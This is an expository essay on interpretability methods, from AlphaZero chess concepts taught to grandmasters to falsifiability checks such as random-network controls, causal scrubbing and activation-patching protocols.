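$$E_k^{\text{human}}(v)-E_k^{\text{AlphaZero}}(v)>0$$

Here $E_k$ is the squared error when rebuilding $v$ from $k$ directions, and the difference had to be positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both tests.

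The second test is a fairly indirect measure of novelty because it compares AlphaZero's activity on two collections of games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in grandmasters' games. Four of the world's best players provided a more direct test. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

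| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles at first and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because there were only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles could have tested this, much as the random positions did for the earlier version of AlphaZero.

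In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero put it on g5 first, where Black could attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The detour draws the pawn to h6, which weakens the black king's position. In one continuation, White then gives up the queen for two lesser pieces and comes out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so the novelty lies in how AlphaZero combines them. Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept. Players may therefore have learned to find such moves even though no one can define the concept.

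The teachability filter limits what researchers can learn from the experiment about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge. It excludes any concept that an earlier version can't learn from a small set of examples, and people might find those concepts the hardest. Not all of the 97.6 per cent of candidates it excluded were too difficult, since the earlier versions already knew many of them and others were probably noise. But the researchers showed the grandmasters only concepts that had already been easy to teach to a network. The method also misses concepts that don't correspond to a single direction.

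### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught the concepts through examples to avoid having to describe them. They point out that any description in ordinary language would make a concept sound like something people already know, and that a truly new one may need a new term. In 2025, Been Kim, who worked on both AlphaZero studies, developed this into a general argument with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos. If people and machines divide up the world differently, the nearest existing word will bring human associations that may not fit. They propose inventing words for machine concepts, and also for human concepts that researchers want machines to learn precisely. A useful word has to be general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something.

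They demonstrated the idea by adding new words to a language model and training only the vector for each one. Using one of these words in a prompt gave better control over the length of an answer, and using another made repeated answers more varied.

These experiments show that a new word can help people control a model. But "length" and "variety" are human concepts that already have names, so the experiments don't show that people can learn a machine's concept by naming it. The grandmasters come closer to showing that people can learn such a concept, and they did so without a new word. In a follow-up later that year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words, then replaced each word with its explanation to see whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations included words that had the right effect on the model but that people saw as unrelated.

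A name could still be useful once people have learned a concept. Chess players use the word "zugzwang" for a position in which any move makes things worse. The word lets them discuss such positions without describing each one, but they also need to have seen some examples.

### Whether people can understand whatever a network learns

New words won't help with any machine concepts that are beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a concept alien if it matters to a network's computation but nobody can translate it into terms people understand. This is much stricter than calling a mechanism alien because nobody reports using it. For example, nobody reports adding by rotation, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method.

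Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the network's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids. In its weak form, they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability can't succeed unless the weak form is true, but they don't argue that either form is true. Their argument gives researchers a reason to hope for the weak form, but no evidence for it.

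Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest by analogy that some minds may be able to understand any other mind of the same class. But simulating a system isn't enough to understand it. Given a very long life, a person could do all of AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand and still not know why it moved the bishop to g5. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves connect understanding with compression, meaning that an explanation should be more concise than what it explains. Being able to simulate a network doesn't guarantee that such an explanation exists.

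The chess experiment gives the conjecture only modest support, partly because of the filter and partly because the grandmasters learned to find some of AlphaZero's moves, whereas the conjecture is about the algorithms that produce them. A player could learn all of AlphaZero's strategic ideas from examples without understanding how the network computes any of them.

Evidence against the conjecture is harder to find, because a failure to explain something may only mean that nobody has found the right explanation yet. Networks that multiply modulo a prime looked complicated until researchers put the numbers in a different order. A long run of failures would be stronger evidence. Researchers could replace AlphaZero's activity with what their best explanation predicts, then test how well the network plays in new positions. If it still played far worse than the original after years of work and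 increasingly long explanations, the weak form would start to look doubtful.

They would need to decide beforehand which abilities count as generalising. Otherwise, someone defending the conjecture could dismiss anything unexplained as memorisation or a collection of heuristics. A mathematical result might test the strong form more decisively, such as a proof that a network can learn some task for which every accurate explanation is too long for a person to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call for work of this kind but haven't yet defined the classes of intelligence the conjecture refers to.

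Teaching experiments could also produce evidence against the conjecture if they included concepts that the earlier versions of AlphaZero struggled to learn. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. If the best players in the world still couldn't learn a concept that clearly helps AlphaZero win, that concept would be a good candidate for an alien concept in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

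## Tests that allow an intuitive hypothesis to fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) accept that hypotheses often start from intuition. They object when researchers also treat intuition as evidence and count a picture or a label as a finding because it makes sense to people.

Intuitions from low dimensions can fail in high dimensions. A random point from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions lies about $\sqrt d$ from the centre. In 1,000 dimensions, nearly every point is between 29 and 34 units away, so the points form a thin shell around the centre. It is natural to picture them clustered near the centre instead, because that is where most values lie in one dimension. Researchers also picture the activity vectors in large language models, which have thousands of dimensions, so their intuition could mislead them in the same way.

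### Two cases where the pictures looked right

Leavitt and Morcos's first case study is saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. A map for a photograph of a cat might highlight the ears, which seems sensible. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained networks with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People notice edges too, so the maps looked convincing whatever the network was doing. When other researchers tested whether saliency maps helped people predict a network's answers, the maps helped only weakly or not at all.

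The other case study concerns single neurons. In 2017, researchers found a neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Other researchers later ablated it, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Several studies found that neurons responding selectively to one class of input were no more important than neurons with no obvious meaning, though the results were mixed.

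Ablation shows only how a network performs without a neuron it had during training, not whether it needed to learn such neurons. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class. The networks still worked with few such neurons, and some performed better.

They use the same topic to show how a researcher can strengthen a hypothesis in stages.

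| Strength | Hypothesis | What is wrong with it, or what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | No result could contradict it, because "foundation" is too vague |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | They might exist without mattering |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should reduce accuracy | It makes a causal prediction |
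| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing those combinations should do more damage | It predicts the size of the effect and where it should appear, and includes a rival |

Many experiments on language models since then would rank as average or better. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, think causal work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than heatmaps did, but they still rate its hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. Steering one feature often changes several behaviours, and the same intervention can work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose between them.

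Lee and colleagues hold interpretability to a higher standard because they hope to use it to evaluate models. Two models can get the same benchmark score in different ways, and one of them may fail when the inputs change. Researchers can use an explanation to foresee that failure only if the explanation is reproducible and correctly predicts how the model behaves on new inputs.

### Networks that have learned nothing

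In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan covers many locations, and if researchers test 1,000 of them at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 will pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the name to any explanation that a method finds in a system known not to contain the mechanism. The simplest check is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random parameters. If $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random copies, then

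$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies with } T_b\ge T}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. The researchers applied this test to three probing tasks.

| What the probe predicted | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with 100 random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer did much better | No layer did significantly better |
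| Parts of speech (BERT) | Layers did better, most of all in the middle | Only the middle layers did significantly better |
| The latitude and longitude of a place (Pythia-160M) | Every layer did much better | The final layers did significantly better |

A probe can succeed on a randomly initialized network because the network still passes on information about its input. The word "excellent" has its own vector before any training, and the network preserves enough of that vector for a probe to learn which words occur in positive reviews. BERT may well represent sentiment, but this probe's accuracy is not evidence that BERT learned to represent it.

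The choice of random copy also matters. For the places, the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers improved the fit slightly, so most of the map was already in the word vectors.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random parameters. In many settings, especially with the larger models, automated labels for the autoencoders' features scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones.

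In the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens. One was active on "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Anderson" and in a sentence about church leaders. Features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens. The result shows that a high score means the label fits the feature, but the feature may represent no more than a word in the network's input. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

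Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed some of its parameters at random values, or kept its feature directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones. However, in the close-to-random version that matched the ordinary interpretability scores, a direction could move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves room for a good deal of learning.

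Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss because they knew which features the data contained. They built vectors from 3,200 invented features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common, and the TopK version recovered 43 per cent. If real features vary as much in how often they occur, a researcher searching an autoencoder's features for an unfamiliar concept may be using a list that omits most of the rare ones.

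### One neuron with three meanings

A comparison with random networks can't show whether a label fits only the text a researcher happened to use. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

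Each list looked convincing on its own. To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated groups of ten sentences without knowing whether each group came from a neuron, a random direction or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, 27 of 33 random directions and 4 of 29 random groups. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections of text.

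The result for random directions most undermines the usual method of naming neurons. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to come from the same neighbourhood and have something in common. Different collections of sentences occupy different regions, so changing the collection changes the neighbourhood. An annotator can therefore see a real pattern in the sentences and still be wrong about what the neuron represents.

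Researchers can reduce the risk by using varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew each neuron's top examples from at least two collections, though the researchers acknowledge that a neuron most active in one kind of writing could still mislead them. Choosing new text that separates the competing labels is better. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on data that mentions only male doctors, with a neuron that makes the model choose masculine words. On similar data, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well. Sentences about female doctors and male nurses would separate the two labels, and only the "doctor" label would suggest that the model infers gender from profession.

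### Many explanations for one network

Even when an explanation passes its tests, others may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of a network small enough to make a full list possible. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A person might work this out as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

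The researchers found 85 circuits in the network that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in 159 places altogether.

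Larger networks had more explanations, and networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

When several explanations fit the same network, that is a serious problem for anyone asking whether the network solves a task as people do, though it may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control it. If a network is compatible with dozens of algorithms, the one a person would report may well be among them, and a researcher who tests only that one would then find that it fits. Researchers could distinguish the clock explanation of modular addition from a rival only because they had thought of both.

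More interventions can narrow the choice of explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network that copies its input $X$ (0 or 1) to two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Removing either component leaves the output unchanged, so the other looks like the whole explanation. A researcher can't choose between these two explanations by preferring the simpler one. But if the researcher sets $A$ to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, which contradicts the explanation that uses only $B$. The same test on $B$ rules out the explanation that uses only $A$, leaving the one that uses both. GPT-2 small's backup heads create a similar difficulty, though nobody knew in advance which of its components to set.

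### Locating a fact and editing it

People often describe remembering as fetching something from where they stored it. If language models stored facts this way, the obvious place to change a fact would be where it is stored. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, a method for locating facts, and used its average results to decide which layers to edit.

In causal tracing, researchers add noise to the words that name a subject and then restore the model's original activity in a few layers. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The layers that bring most of the probability back are supposed to hold the fact.

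Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether locating a fact in a model helps in editing it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, then edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer. If facts were stored in the layers where tracing found them, edits should work best in those layers. At layer 6, which the editing method usually targets, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

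Edits at layer 6 succeeded almost completely on average, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But that success is hard to reconcile with the idea that facts are stored where tracing locates them, because tracing placed many of the facts well outside the layers that researchers usually edit. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. On that task, tracing predicted success to some extent, but always choosing the same early-to-middle layer worked better.

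Causal tracing can still be right about where information appears, despite these results. An edit only has to introduce a new answer somewhere the rest of the model will use it, which can be different from where the old answer came from. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, suggest that researchers had located a component without working out what it does, and so expected the wrong result from changing it.

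The study also shows a weakness in a common way of checking an explanation, in which researchers find a component, edit it and take the change in behaviour as confirmation. The explanation would have passed that check here. Hase and colleagues learned more because they also edited the layers that, according to the explanation, were the wrong ones to edit.

### Causal scrubbing on the Dallas prompt

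Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests whether an explanation leaves anything out. Researchers replace all the activity that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and measure how well the model still works. Suppose the explanation is that a model answers "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by going from city to state and from state to capital. A simplified test would go like this:

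1. Write the explanation as a diagram, with arrows from city to state and from state to capital.
2. Match the diagram to the network. For example, some group of middle-layer features at "Dallas" represents the state and nothing else that matters.
3. Replace the activity of those features with their activity on a prompt about another city in the same state, such as Houston. According to the explanation, the two are interchangeable.
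4. Replace the activity of any component that the explanation leaves out with its activity on a random prompt, perhaps one about Chicago.
5. Repeat this for many cities and see how often the model still gives the right capital.

In the full method, researchers work backwards from the output and choose replacements separately for each part of the diagram. They usually measure the model's loss, but accuracy makes a simpler example. Suppose a model normally gets 90 per cent of the capitals right, 2 per cent when every activity comes from a random prompt, and 68 per cent after scrubbing. The explanation then accounts for

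$$\frac{68-2}{90-2}=75\%$$

of the model's performance.

Claude 3.5 Haiku also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, which the two-step explanation omits. Swapping Texas features for California features still produced "Sacramento", so that experiment supported the explanation despite the omission. In causal scrubbing, the shortcut would receive activity from the prompt about Chicago and might promote "Springfield". Any resulting mistakes would show that the explanation was incomplete.

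Causal scrubbing is worse at detecting unnecessary detail. If someone claimed that the middle-layer features represented the particular city, researchers could replace the features' activity only with activity from other prompts about Dallas. This replacement changes less, so the claim would probably do well even if the features represented only the state. Researchers would have to notice separately that activity from prompts about Houston works just as well. An explanation can also pass because two errors cancel out.

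### Severe tests

Vilas and colleagues recommend severe testing, an idea that cognitive neuroscientists have recently adopted from the philosophy of science. A test is severe if a wrong hypothesis would probably fail it. Researchers should therefore ask how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent.

Suppose a correct explanation passes a test 95 per cent of the time. If wrong explanations pass 80 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If wrong explanations pass 10 per cent of the time, the factor is 9.5. The test may look the same in both cases, and a researcher who has tried it only on an explanation they believe can't know how often wrong explanations pass.

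Researchers can estimate how often wrong explanations pass by trying the method on cases where they know the answer. Vilas and colleagues suggest testing it on systems whose design is known. Wu and colleagues came close to this when they checked the coset interventions and found that these gave supportive results even for a false explanation. Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues used random networks and invented features to test probes and autoencoders in the same way.

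How severe a test is also depends on the rival hypothesis. A model that improvises its rhymes would respond to steering at the last word of a couplet's first line, but not to suppressing a rhyme word at the line break. The suppression test overturned the couplet researchers' own expectation that the model improvised.

Vilas and colleagues warn that avoiding theories doesn't solve the problem, since researchers still choose what to study and measure. Neuroscientists who set out to map the brain's connections in full detail hoped the map would reveal how the brain thinks, but critics say the project promised too much.

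### A worked protocol: counting fruit

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model answers "Count the fruits: apple, chair, plum, lamp, pear, spoon." Most people would report keeping a running total: 1 at "apple", 2 at "plum" and 3 at "pear". The intuitive hypothesis is that the model does the same, with each word's position getting the total from the previous position.

Intuition about the transformer architecture suggests an alternative to keeping a running total of the fruits in a list. Within a single forward pass, moving the total from one word to the next takes another layer, so a model with 30 layers couldn't carry it through a list of 40 words. But an attention head can read every word at once, so the model might only mark each word as a fruit or not, then combine the marks when it has to answer.

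A probe that reads the total at "lamp" couldn't show that the model uses that total, so the researcher turns to activation patching. They prepare two variants of the original list. The first replaces "chair" with "fig", which raises the answer from 3 to 4. The second swaps "chair" and "apple", which leaves the answer at 3. Before running the experiment, they write down what each hypothesis predicts for the original list.

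| Activity copied into the original list | Running total | Gathering at the end |
|---|---|---|
| From "fig" in the second list to "chair" | 4 | 4 |
| From "lamp" in the second list to "lamp" | 4 | 3 |
| From "lamp" in the third list to "lamp" | 3 | 3 |

The first row checks that the method works, since both hypotheses predict a change. If the answer stays at 3, the experiment has failed and the other rows mean little. The second row distinguishes the two hypotheses. The word "lamp" is the same in both lists, so only a total carried forward from the earlier words should change the answer. An answer of 4 refutes gathering at the end, and an answer of 3 refutes the running total. The third row checks that the patch isn't simply disrupting the model.

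The researcher also sets thresholds in advance. They might require the second patch to raise the answer by exactly one in at least half of 200 lists, and the third to change it in fewer than 5 per cent. If the second patch works in only 20 per cent of the lists, the result supports neither hypothesis well, and the researcher shouldn't pick the closer one. They then repeat the experiment with lists of tools and animals, and with other layouts, in case the result holds only for fruit separated by commas.

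To test the claim that the model learned to represent a running total, the researcher next trains the same probe on 99 copies of the model with random parameters, as a null control. Even a random attention head mixes in information from earlier words, so some of these probes will probably do better than guessing. If none does as well as the probe on the trained model, $p$ is 0.01, which would support the claim that training improved the representation.

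These tests can still give the wrong answer if the model uses a method that isn't in the table. Suppose it counts the fruits in each group of three words and adds the subtotals at the end. The first patch would change the first subtotal and produce 4. The second would have no effect, because "lamp" begins a new group, and the third would have no effect either. Every result would match gathering at the end, so the researcher would accept a wrong hypothesis.

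Patching every word in turn would reveal the subtotals, because changing the activity at "plum" would change the answer. That makes it worth doing, but it helps only with mechanisms that differ in which words they use. When Gurnee and colleagues began studying line breaks, they could have written a careful protocol comparing a running count of characters with a memorised line length, but nobody would have listed a curve that attention heads rotate as a third possibility.
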